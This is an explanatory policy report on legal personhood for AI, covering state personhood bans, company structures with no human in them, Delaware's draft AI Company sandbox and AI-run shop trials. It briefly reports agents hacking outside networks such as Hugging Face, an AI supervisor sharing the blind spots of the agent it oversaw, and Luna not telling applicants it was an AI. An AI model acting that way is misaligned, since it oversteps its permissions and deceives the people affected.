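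Ohio's bill does list grounds for making a parent company pay damages, such as deliberately leaving its subsidiary too poor to pay them. A victim might then receive more money if the parent were rich. But in the third-stage factory, the parent is another company run by the same AI, so no human would have to answer for the accident.

### How a company can lose its last human

Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued that American law already allows an AI to run a company with no human in it. He used the limited liability company, or LLC, a form whose owners are called members and set most of its rules in a contract called the operating agreement. Brensing explains the opening: the statutes do not expressly require human agency. The founder would proceed in four steps:

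1. She forms company A, with an operating agreement that makes it follow the AI's decisions.
2. She forms company B with the same agreement.
3. She makes each company a member of the other.
4. She withdraws from both.

Each company still has a member, so neither has to dissolve for lack of one. If company A owns the motor factory, this is the third stage. The AI has no legal status, but it directs an entity that can own property, make contracts and sue. In a passage that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki summarized Bayern's result as showing that anyone can confer personhood on an algorithm by putting it in control of an LLC.

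The AI personhood bans in force leave open the possibility of AI running a company. Idaho's law denies personhood to AI but preserves it for companies. The original text of Tennessee's bill, as reproduced by LegiPlex, defined "person" to include corporations and exclude AI. AI Frontiers concludes that such laws do not settle whether something that is not a person may run a corporation. Ohio's and Missouri's bans on AI officers would come closer to preventing this, but a founder could argue that an operating agreement telling a company to follow a program does not appoint an officer.

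Daniel Gervais and John Nay similarly argued in *Science* in 2023 that an existing company form could be left without any human in charge. They saw an advantage in this because a company gives courts something to act against when an AI misbehaves. LoPucki had drawn the opposite conclusion in 2017. According to Brensing, LoPucki warned that such companies would help people evade responsibility, assist illegal business and undermine democratic control. LoPucki wanted legislatures to stop algorithms from forming companies without adequate human oversight.

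Bayern's argument rests on a reading of statutes, and a judge who disliked the result might find a reason to appoint a human or wind up the company. Some newer disclosure rules are also an obstacle. EU law requires companies to disclose the people who ultimately own or control them, which an ownerless pair of companies could not do. The United States passed a similar requirement in 2021, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it in March 2025.

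A legislature would have to change company law to close the gap, because redefining "person" would leave it open. It could require every company to have at least one human with the power to overrule its AI, and dissolve any company that went without one for, say, ninety days. That would prevent the four-step arrangement, but it would not guarantee that the human understood the business or ever overruled the AI.

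### A European pilot with a human-run parent

Brensing, an independent researcher who favours limited legal personhood for AI, proposes using the company form openly and with safeguards. An AI would act through an operating company with a fixed purpose, owned by a holding company under human control. The operating company could hold assets, make contracts and appear in court. The humans in the holding company could inspect what the operating company does and reverse the arrangement. A pilot with EU limited companies is under development.

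None of the American bans would stop a similar arrangement, because only the companies are legal persons. For the motor factory, the proposal resembles the second stage with better documentation. The fixed purpose is an improvement, because an AI that may only make motors has no authority to buy a newspaper.

The holding company is supposed to provide ultimate human liability, but limited liability would normally shield it from the operating company's debts unless it separately promised to cover them. National rules may also require a human in the operating company. German law, for example, allows only a human to be managing director of a limited company, so a pilot there would need a person to hold the office while the AI made the decisions. The same arrangement would get round Ohio's ban.

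### Companies that arrive from another state

American states generally accept that a company's state of registration decides who may run it. A founder who disliked Ohio's rules could therefore register the company elsewhere and still buy a factory in Ohio. Delaware is considering a draft law for Artificial Intelligence Companies (AICs), which an AI agent would manage.

Suppose such a company bought the motor factory, and its AI manager ordered copper from an Ohio supplier. House Bill 469 voids the appointment of an AI manager in "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity", with no exception for companies from outside Ohio. An Ohio judge might have to hold that nobody with authority had signed the order. The supplier waiting for payment would then be the first to suffer.

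The company could also challenge the Ohio rule itself. In *Metropolitan Life v. Ward* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not tax out-of-state insurers more heavily merely to favour its own. That case concerned protectionism rather than machine managers, and Ohio would argue that its rule treats all companies alike. The outcome is uncertain enough that litigation could last for years, and an industry that doubles every year would grow fourfold in two years.

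Idaho's cut-off date also leaves the status of AICs unclear. The law protects entities that Idaho recognised before July 2022, and nobody had created an AIC by then. A judge could refuse to recognise an AIC because of the date, or could treat it as a new kind of company and protect it, since the clause exists to protect companies.

A state would be in a stronger position if it regulated the factory instead of the company. It could require every plant on its territory to have a named human with the authority and equipment to shut it down. The rule would apply equally to companies from Ohio, Delaware or abroad, and an inspector could check compliance by asking that person to switch off a machine.

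### AI agents that nobody owns

All these laws assume that some person or organization can be held responsible for the AI. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, the agent goes on running for years, and then it harms someone. An agent could also be hard to trace to a responsible party from the start if volunteers around the world had written its code.

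Ohio's bill would make the victim's position worse. It places responsibility on the AI's owner or user, but here that person is dead or unknown. The agent's money would also belong to that person. Because the bill voids any attempt to hold the AI itself liable, a court could not order the agent to pay, even if it had millions and offered them.

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose giving ownerless AI agents a limited form of personhood modeled on maritime law. Ships can do great damage while their owners are far away or hidden behind shell companies, so courts allow a claimant to sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear, the court can seize the vessel or its cargo and sell it to pay the judgment. Under the proposal, a court could similarly take an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

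The comparison with ships supports seizing an AI's assets more than it supports giving AI rights. A ship can be sued, but it cannot vote, found a company or buy another ship. A legislature could let courts take an ownerless agent's servers and money and still deny it personhood, as long as the law omitted a clause like Ohio's that voids such claims.

Finding the assets is harder than authorising the seizure. Whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the coins, regardless of who can legally own them, and an agent could move its coins before the court order arrived. It could also copy itself to a server abroad. Factories are easier to seize. An ownerless AI that ran the motor plant could send its money away, but the building, the land and the heavier machines would still be there for bailiffs to take.

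### The dispute over the bans

Supporters' best case for these laws is that companies already argue in court that their AI systems are responsible for the harm they cause. In 2024, Air Canada told a tribunal that its customer service chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and responsible for its own actions. Schneier sees this as part of a wider pattern in which AI companies treat their systems' output as protected human speech when someone tries to regulate it, and as the machine's own doing when it hurts someone. Birhane and colleagues likewise fear that theories of robot rights could shield today's AI industry from legal accountability.

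Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, argued in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026) that "AI should assist humans, not replace human responsibility." He has also said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should*. Tennessee's sponsors worried about AI holding public and corporate office. The Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites robots appointed as chief executives and a candidate in Wyoming who tried to run an AI system for public office. The resulting law only defines a word, so it doesn't directly address either concern.

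Some sponsors argue from religion or biology. Claggett appeals to the doctrine that only humans bear the image of God. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* finds that legislators in Idaho and Utah made being genetically human the test of personhood but exempted corporations. Kalantry agrees that AI should not be a legal person but thinks these states need a better reason, such as the difficulty victims would have recovering money.

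Critics reply that the bans add little accountability. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument and made the airline pay without any statute on AI personhood. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* notes that courts can already hold several parties responsible for one harm. Missouri's bill might even reduce accountability, because a company that followed federal guidance on managing AI risk would escape punitive damages and criminal liability for negligence, including gross negligence. The motor company's directors would benefit much more from that protection than from a declaration that their AI is not a person.

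The stronger objection is to declaring that AI is not conscious. In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. The figure shows that specialists are divided, but it doesn't show that conscious AI is likely or measure what the public wants. This division is awkward for Ohio's bill, which declares AI systems "nonsentient" for all legal purposes without distinguishing present systems from future ones.

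Rost's main objection is that none of the laws includes a way to reopen the question. He suggests that a ban could expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or that a finding by a scientific body such as the National Academies could trigger a review. The United Kingdom has a standing committee that advises Parliament on which animals are sentient, so that the law can reflect new scientific findings.

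A later legislature can repeal any of these laws by an ordinary vote, so Rost overstates the point when he writes that they close the question permanently. Critics have only recently begun to organise, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found virtually no organised opposition to the bills. A court might also intervene. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has a pending challenge to Utah's law, arguing that it takes a decision away from judges.

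The main problem is inertia, which a renewal date would easily address. But if a ban on AI property lapsed through neglect during a period of fast industrial growth, AI systems could acquire factories before legislators agreed on a replacement. A compulsory review that left the ban in force until lawmakers voted to change it would avoid this. Such a review would suit a property ban better than it would suit a declaration about consciousness, which the state doesn't need in order to decide who may own a factory.

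AI Frontiers prefers narrower bans, such as on AI voting or on AI access to bank accounts and the stock market, together with small trials of different kinds of legal status. It also takes seriously the argument that property rights could give AI a reason to obey the law. Officials can check whether narrow bans are obeyed. For example, a bank knows who opened an account more easily than a court can establish who really decides for a company. But the bank would see the motor company's name, so an AI that controlled the company could still use its account.

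### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose a third option, which gives AI systems legal duties but no rights. Brensing describes this as designing AI agents to be "legal actors" that must refuse unlawful instructions. The agent would work loyally for its owner within the law. If a director told the AI at the motor factory to switch off the fume filters at night, it would refuse.

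This duty covers the second-stage factory, which the personhood bans miss, because it applies to what the AI does, not what it owns. It also addresses the worry that automating the state would remove people who can resist orders. O'Keefe and colleagues want law-following AI particularly in high-stakes settings such as government, where it could restore some resistance to illegal orders.

An AI with no property cannot pay a fine, so the penalties would have to fall on people and companies. A state could test agents before licensing them for factories or public offices, and punish a developer who sold one that broke the law on request. Some bans on AI personhood might obstruct this approach if lawmakers placed the duty to obey the law on the AI itself. Wisconsin's bill, for instance, would have barred AI systems from holding responsibilities as well as rights. Lawmakers could avoid the conflict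 by requiring developers to build agents that refuse illegal requests.

Current AI agents are not reliable enough for anyone to depend on them to obey the law. In July 2026, an AI model in a poorly controlled OpenAI experiment hacked the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Schneier reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed many cases of agents breaking into outside networks to achieve their goals. Nobody had told the agents to break the law, so agents would need to avoid illegal shortcuts of their own as well as refuse illegal orders.

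Even a perfectly obedient agent would have to interpret vague laws. A ban on "excessive" fumes doesn't define how much is excessive, and an AI that decides thousands of such questions a day does part of a judge's work. Courts could correct its interpretations only if somebody brought the cases to them.

Obeying the law would also not limit how much an AI controls. An AI could legally run every motor factory in the country, and if its company successfully lobbied for weaker rules, the AI would follow the weaker rules.

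## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by AI

The American bans on AI personhood don't stop an AI from running a company, because it can do so without being a person. Delaware officials want to write that arrangement into law and test it. Their decision matters outside the state because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

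Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, asked the state's AI Commission whether Delaware should allow an AI agent to start a limited liability company. She thought an agent probably couldn't do so under the state's rules, because they involve various "human touches", Government Technology reported. A resolution gave the commission until January 2026 to draft a law for a regulatory sandbox, according to Delaware News. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which approved firms test something under supervision, exempt from some rules. The draft appeared in June, Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported.

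*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, which an AI agent manages "without routine human supervision or intervention". The AIC can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It has one owner, called the member, who receives the profit, while the AI owns nothing. An AIC that held the motor factory would therefore resemble the second stage, in which an AI gives the orders and the profit goes to somebody else. An AIC may not be the member of another AIC, which rules out the simplest way of leaving a company with no human in charge.

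### One AIC from application to dissolution

Suppose the motor company is a Delaware corporation and wants an AI agent to manage its plant. It applies to the Sandbox Committee, describing the test, the risks to customers and bystanders, how it would wind everything down if officials stopped it, and every rule it wants to be exempt from. It also has to prove that it and the future AIC have enough capital, and swear that it is technically and operationally able to terminate the agent.

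The Sandbox Administrator, who is the secretary of state or someone she chooses, has ten business days to review the application. The committee normally decides within 30 days of the filing and can extend the deadline by another 30. If the company asks to be excused from a limit on fumes, the agency that enforces the limit can refuse, and the committee has to accept the refusal. Nobody can exempt the company from criminal or consumer protection law.

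After approval, the company files a public certificate that names the AIC, its member and its purpose. It pays in the starting capital and appoints the agent as manager. The company has 24 months to complete the test, starting on the day the administrator issues a registration number.

The agent can now buy copper, set prices and sign contracts. Before dealing with a supplier, the AIC must disclose that it is a temporary test, that Delaware does not endorse it and that its member has a liability shield. The AIC may test its business only with entities such as companies and public bodies, so it could sell motors to a pump manufacturer but not to a hobbyist.

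The draft requires the agent to document each of its actions in a signed record. It would also presume that the AIC knows any fact its agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. If the plant's own tests showed that a batch of motors overheated, the AIC would struggle to argue that it didn't know because nobody had read the results.

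The member can retrain or replace the agent, read all the records and close the company. But membership alone does not give it authority to sign contracts for the AIC. If the AIC loses its agent, the member must run the plant and appoint a new agent within 30 days. After 30 days without one, a court may dissolve the company. People could therefore take the factory back from a bad AI for a month, but they would probably have to move it into an ordinary company to keep it.

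The motor company notifies the administrator at least 30 days before the test period ends and must stop within 60 days after it ends. If the AIC has promised repairs beyond the end of the test, the motor company must provide them or find someone who will. The end of the test does not itself dissolve the AIC, so the member dissolves it. The AIC sells the machines and pays its debts. It can give known creditors a deadline of at least 120 days to submit claims, while others have three years from the day it publishes a newspaper notice. The member receives whatever is left and files a certificate of cancellation.

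### Which levers people keep

The draft leaves many levers with officials, the member and the courts. For each lever, the table shows who has the legal power, what gives that power real effect, and how quickly it works.

| Lever | Legal power | Real effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Committee, by six of ten votes | Strong, since no AIC can exist without it | About 30 days, before the AIC owns anything |
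| Minimum capital | Secretary of state sets the amount | Depends on a figure the draft leaves blank | In place from the first day |
| Duty to top up the capital | Falls on the member, and creditors can enforce it | Limited to what the member owns | As slow as a lawsuit |
| Signed records | Administrator can demand them | Depends on their accuracy and on someone reading them | Prompt, once somebody asks |
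| Ability to terminate the agent | Member swears to it | Unproven until somebody tries it | Minutes, if it works |
| Suspension, or an order to dissolve | Administrator alone | Depends on the member obeying or the switch working | Immediate, though winding up may take years |
| Dissolution by a court | Creditor, secretary of state or attorney general applies | Strong, since a receiver can take over the assets | As slow as the court |
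| Ban on banking | Written into the law | Closes one industry and leaves the rest open | In place from the first day |
| 24-month test limit | Automatic | Ends the business but not its remaining duties | Fixed date, plus up to 60 days |
| 30-month programme | Automatic, unless legislators extend it | Ends the sandbox for everyone | Fixed date |

Admission is the strongest of these levers because the committee uses it before an AIC has assets, employees or customers to defend. Suspension is the fastest because the administrator doesn't have to ask a court first. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken a rule or is about to, and harm to the interests of Delaware's residents is also enough.

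Suspension takes legal effect even if the agent ignores it, but its practical effect depends on the ability to terminate the agent. The Delaware General Assembly's draft requires a sworn statement of this ability but no demonstration. The committee may attach conditions to its approval, so it could easily require a demonstration and have it repeated every few months. For a factory, it might also ask for a switch that cuts power to the machines without going through the agent.

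The draft is weaker on changes to the agent. A member may alter the agent's structure, abilities and training without amending the AIC's operating agreement, as long as the agreement's summary of the agent stays correct. The draft does not require the committee to approve the new version. If METR's measured time horizons keep growing at their recent pace, the best agents will handle tasks about a hundred times as long at the end of a test as at the beginning. The committee might approve an agent that is competent at scheduling and find two years later that a much more capable agent is running the plant.

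Banking is the only business the draft excludes. When a reporter asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the principal drafter, said "fair enough" but didn't believe a company would do that, according to Spotlight Delaware. The draft also doesn't forbid an AIC to spend money on elections, one of the dangers Hoel and Aguirre describe in *The Rights Monster*. The committee could refuse applications for either activity, but a different committee could accept them.

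The time limits would apply even if nobody noticed a problem. The programme would start within six months of the law's enactment and run for 30 months, and the whole Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. Legislators could also amend or repeal the AIC chapter at any time, and every existing AIC would have to comply with the changes. This would make it harder for an AIC to argue that a new rule takes away rights it already had.

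However, legislators might have to decide whether to extend the Act before they see the committee's final report. The report is due six months after the last test ends, so if tests continue until the programme closes, it could arrive up to six months after the Act has expired. The committee may publish interim reports but doesn't have to. Also, a firm that joined in the programme's tenth month could not use its full 24 months before the programme ended. The committee could solve both problems by setting an early deadline for applications, which the draft allows.

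### Who pays if the AIC cannot

The member's liability shield is the main reason to join. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive was to test an autonomous entity with such a shield, and compared it with an ordinary limited liability company. If the AIC had adequate capital when a harm occurred, the member is not liable for that harm merely because the AIC was its instrument or agent.

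The shield does not protect a member that used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or that allowed business it should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The draft also preserves liability for the member's own conduct, so an injured worker could argue that the motor company trained the agent carelessly. But she would have to persuade a court that the company should have watched the agent more closely, even though the draft defines an AI agent as software that works without routine supervision.

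Adequate capital means, among other things, that the AIC can pay its debts, that its assets exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount, and that it holds at least that amount in cash or something close to cash. The secretary of state would set the minimum. If she set it at $1 million for the motor factory and a fire did $10 million of damage, the AIC might have met the test on the day of the fire and still be unable to pay most of the victims. The draft also requires "sufficient capital" for the business, so a court could find that $1 million had never been enough, but nobody would know beforehand whether it would. The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but does not require it.

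The duty to top up the capital might help those victims, but two clauses conflict. One lets creditors enforce the duty, while the other provides that the member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. Suppose the AIC has $2 million in assets and owes $10 million. The member would have to add $9 million to restore a surplus of $1 million. If judges follow the first clause, the member loses most of its limited liability. If they follow the second, the duty fails after a serious accident, when victims most need it. Legislators should resolve the conflict before they vote.

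Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the shield looked too generous and lacked a developed justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Chesterman objects more broadly that company law already struggles with owners who take risks at other people's expense, and that a similar shield for AI would make this worse by letting people hide behind "synthetic fronts". *How to Count AIs*, by contrast, favours limited liability for the owners of its proposed A-corps. It argues that companies are the closest existing comparison and that the ordinary rule should apply unless evidence turns up against it.

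That comparison leaves out the penalties human employees face. An engineer who ignores a fire risk may lose her job or be sued. An AI agent has no salary or savings to lose, so more of the pressure to prevent accidents has to come from the owner, whom the shield protects.

### A company behind the company

During the trial, the sandbox chapter would admit only companies and similar entities as members, although the AIC chapter would also allow humans. The motor company could therefore set up a subsidiary whose only purpose was to be the AIC's member. Victims who had exhausted the AIC's money could pursue the subsidiary, but the subsidiary's owner would have limited liability too.

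The application requires the future member to prove that it has enough capital, but after admission the continuing capital test applies only to the AIC. The subsidiary could pass most of its money to its parent company the following month, and its duty to top up the AIC would then be worth little. A guarantee from the parent company would close this gap, and the committee could ask for one.

The rule that an AIC may not be the member of another AIC can also be avoided. The draft does not expressly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary Delaware limited liability company, which can itself be the member of an AIC. The AI that managed the motor factory could use such a company to own a second AIC that made copper wire. The committee would see the second application and could refuse it. Outside the sandbox, where no committee would check, legislators would need a rule requiring each AIC's ownership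 to trace back to a human being.

The draft does require some people to be involved. Each application names an individual as the contact for the committee, and the member gives the details of a human representative to the AIC's registered agent, the firm that accepts legal papers for the AIC. The registered agent must have a person in its Delaware office during business hours and must serve more than 50 companies that aren't AICs. These people make it easier to deliver a lawsuit, but none of them has to understand the factory or be able to overrule its AI.

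### Why capital rules fail for many small AI companies

Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, modelled these problems in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats legal personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability and asks when owners and developers would still take enough care to prevent harm. Zucca concludes that a capital requirement for each company largely stops working when companies cost almost nothing to create.

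For example, suppose the motor factory has 100 robots, and each has a 1% chance a year of causing an accident that does $5 million of damage. Safety guards costing $20,000 a year per robot would prevent the accidents. If one company with $10 million owns all the robots, the guards cost it $2 million a year and save it about $4.5 million in expected compensation, so it buys them.

Now the owner puts each robot into its own AIC with $100,000. The total capital is still $10 million, but a victim can collect no more than $100,000. The guards still cost $2 million a year but now save only $100,000 in expected compensation, so the owner leaves them out. Requiring five robots per company would hardly help, because the guards would then save only about $500,000. Zucca likewise finds that entities of just a few units preserve most of the liability shield.

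The second difficulty is that many AI companies may run on the same model. Insurance works because accidents usually happen to different people at different times, so everyone's premiums can cover the few who have losses at any one time. Suppose 1,000 of these companies, with unrelated owners, each hold $1 million, and a defect in their shared model causes each to do $5 million of damage in the same week. The damage comes to $5 billion, but the companies can pay only $1 billion. Pooling their risks beforehand would not have helped, because they all need the money at once.

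The model's developer is best placed to prevent such a failure, but Zucca argues that under current liability rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm its model's defects cause. To give the developer enough reason to be careful, the law would have to make it bear nearly all of the $4 billion that the AICs can't pay. If nobody could check how much safety work the developer had done, it would have to bear the full $5 billion.

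Zucca compares this with securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors. A lender that keeps none of the risk has little reason to check whether the borrowers can repay, so regulators make lenders keep at least 5% of it. In this comparison, the AI developer is the lender and the victims are investors who never agreed to buy and couldn't judge the price. A 5% share of the uncovered loss in the example would be $200 million. Zucca notes that the 5% rule serves a different purpose and uses it to show how far existing practice is from what the model requires.

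Higher capital requirements may not solve the problem either. Insurance regulation uses a 99.5% standard, which roughly means holding enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. A shared failure that happens once in 500 years can fall outside that standard. A firm that halved the chance of such a failure would then need the same capital as before, so it would gain almost nothing.

In Zucca's view, limited liability could work for AI companies if courts added together the liabilities of all entities under common control, if developers paid for harm from defects in their models and held capital for that purpose, and if regulators judged capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency. Delaware's draft has no rule for combining the liabilities of AICs that share an owner, and it puts no separate duty on developers.

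Inside the sandbox, the committee could prevent most of the splitting, because each new test needs its own application and members would notice if the motor company filed a hundred. Every operating agreement must also summarise how the agent was built and trained, so officials could work out which AICs share a model and require more capital from those running on a popular one.

The danger would grow if Delaware made the AIC permanently available without a committee. Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to be able to move the AIC Act from the sandbox into ordinary law if the trial goes well. But a trial with a few dozen AICs probably wouldn't produce a rare shared failure, even if the risk were serious. Two years without incident would show that AI agents can keep accounts and pay suppliers, but would show very little about what happens when a thousand of them fail at the same time.

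### Closed files and decisions without appeal

An AIC's certificate of formation is public, so voters could learn who owned the company and what it was for. Records that applicants and participants give to the committee would be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act, so voters could not demand them, but officials could share them with other agencies, foreign regulators, grand juries and the state auditor. The committee would have to leave confidential material out of the final report it publishes.

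There are decent reasons to protect some of these files, since a company that had to publish its agent's weaknesses might attract hackers or might not report those weaknesses. But the exemption covers far more than trade secrets. If the motor factory's AI injured three workers and the company reported this to the administrator, a local newspaper would have no right to see the report. The four legislators on the committee could read it, but they would have no vote and would have to keep it confidential. Requiring officials to publish a short account of every serious accident would fix much of this without exposing how the agent works.

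Under the draft, the committee's decisions to admit, refuse or suspend a company would also not be open to judicial review under the state's administrative law "or otherwise appealable". A company that the administrator suspends could appeal only to the committee.

Barring appeals makes the levers faster to use, because a company could not easily go to court to delay a suspension for two years while its factory kept running. But neighbours who thought the committee had approved a dangerous factory could not appeal either, and would usually have to wait until they were harmed and could sue the AIC. A narrower rule could let a suspension take effect at once and allow an appeal afterwards, and give people affected by an admission the same right to appeal.

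The lack of review matters more because a few officials have so much power. The governor appoints four of the committee's ten voting members and the secretary of state appoints two. They can dismiss these six at any time, and six votes are enough for any decision. The secretary of state also chairs the committee, sets the minimum capital and either runs the sandbox or chooses who does. The chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court has a vote too, although that court may later hear appeals in disputes about AICs.

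### The case for the trial

John Nay, founder of the company Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez set out the supporters' reasons in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). They argue that autonomous commerce is already possible and that prohibiting it is unlikely to work. If the United States doesn't offer a carefully designed legal form for it, they expect it to move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. They argue that a company form would give victims a defendant and regulators a log to inspect.

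Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that AI agents create an accountability gap that existing law alone cannot close, because courts need ways to identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm and ensure there is money to pay for it. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee that studied the sandbox, pointed out that the investment bank Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to stock trading platforms. An AI agent has also managed a shop in San Francisco since April.

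The draft addresses part of this gap. Its signed records and its presumption that an AIC knows what its agent knows would make lawsuits against an AIC easier to win than lawsuits against a chain of developers and software suppliers who each took reasonable care. But Delaware could adopt both rules for ordinary companies that use AI, without adding a new liability shield.

The argument about moving offshore is weaker. It may hold for software that trades shares, which can run almost anywhere. A motor factory can't leave so easily, and the state where it stands can regulate it whoever owns it. Firms that want to stay anonymous would have no reason to apply for a programme that inspects their records. The sandbox would mostly attract companies already willing to obey the law, so it could teach officials about careful operators without bringing the others under control.

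Delaware does face competition from abroad. Argentina's government has sent its Congress a bill for a "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots could run without any shareholders. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), the bill would still require a human who answers for the company's debts. Argentina's proposal seems stricter than Delaware's on that point, so competition doesn't explain why Delaware's member needs such a strong liability shield.

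Delaware also has a financial interest. Taxes and fees from companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new kind of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", Spotlight Delaware reported. Each AIC would pay a $1,000 annual tax, and if it became insolvent, the state would collect this tax before other creditors were paid.

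Ten thousand AICs would bring in only $10 million a year, so the tax matters little unless the form becomes very common. But the state charges by the company, so it earns more when owners split their business into many small entities, which is the risk in Zucca's model. In the example with 100 robots, the tax would cost the owner $100,000 a year, while splitting would save about $1.9 million (the $2 million for guards, less $100,000 in expected compensation). The official who would set the capital requirement has publicly argued for the revenue that a lenient requirement might attract.

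Norm Ai also has an interest, because it leads the public-private partnership that is developing how industry will use AICs. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) notes that the official who would run the scheme and the founder of the firm building it made their case together. This doesn't prove that their reasons are wrong, but it is good grounds for giving the power to set capital requirements to someone who is not responsible for raising revenue.

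### Questions from Congress and the state of the bill

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. He asked for documents about safety assessments and industry's role, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI, according to TechSpot. Meyer had shown his support in April. When the investor Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency, Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox initiative.

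Meyer's office's only public response to Comer's letter was to tell the news site Ars Technica that it was reviewing the letter. The inquiry may not last. Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, is due to take over the committee, and in November he warned thirteen allies of President Trump to keep their records for upcoming investigations (Sprunt, 2026, *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*). Garcia could continue Comer's inquiry, but it would have to compete with those investigations for the committee's time.

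Quinn reported that nobody had introduced the bill in Delaware's legislature as of 19 November. Cyndie Romer, a state representative who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, expects legislators to consider it in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax and fees, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. If it became law in June 2027, the programme would have to start by December, and the Act would expire in June 2030 unless legislators renewed it.

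## Field trials of AI in shops, factories and public offices

AI agents already manage a few small businesses under ordinary company law. The best known is Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco that an agent called Luna has run since April 2026. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. As in the second stage of the motor factory, an AI gives the orders while people own the business and answer for it in court. The AIC in Delaware's draft law would add a liability shield to much the same arrangement.

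### From an office fridge to a shop

Andon Labs began with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. Models did badly at first. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrongly concluded that someone had hacked its bank account and tried to contact the FBI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline.

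Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, managed by an AI called Claudius. The first version used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. After Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

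But Anthropic changed much more than the model. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which was one of the most effective changes. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, had also begun to tire of pressing it for discounts, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from newer models. Customers were less friendly at the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters manipulated the AI running their office machine into giving away its entire stock and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

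Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss named Seymour Cash to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same underlying model and sharing many of its blind spots. A government that used AI inspectors to watch AI-run factories would have the same problem if both used the same model.

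People caught some of the worst mistakes, including two that someone without expertise could prevent by reading the messages. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius, which had no authority to employ anyone, also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

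### What Luna decides and what people do

Luna has more authority than Claudius had. It chose the shop's stock, prices, opening hours and logo, and commissioned a mural. Fortune (2026) describes it as a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. The human staff greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

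| Task | Luna's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Chose what kind of shop to open | Signed the lease |
| Hiring | Interviewed applicants and made offers | Employ the staff and guarantee their pay |
| Prices | Sets them | Put price labels on the goods against Luna's instructions |
| Stock | Orders it | Unpack it and look after the shop floor |
| Dismissal | Recommended it after a prompt | Prompted, reviewed and carried it out |

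Luna hired staff largely on its own. RetailWire reports that it held interviews of five to 15 minutes, offered jobs to about half of the applicants and did not tell them it was an AI unless they asked. The founders told Good Morning America that they watched without intervening, even when Luna rejected people they would have considered. Luna then failed to schedule any staff for opening day, according to SFist (2026).

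The first employee to be dismissed had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and kept giving warnings and arranging extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Stan quotes a founder, Lukas Petersson, who thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

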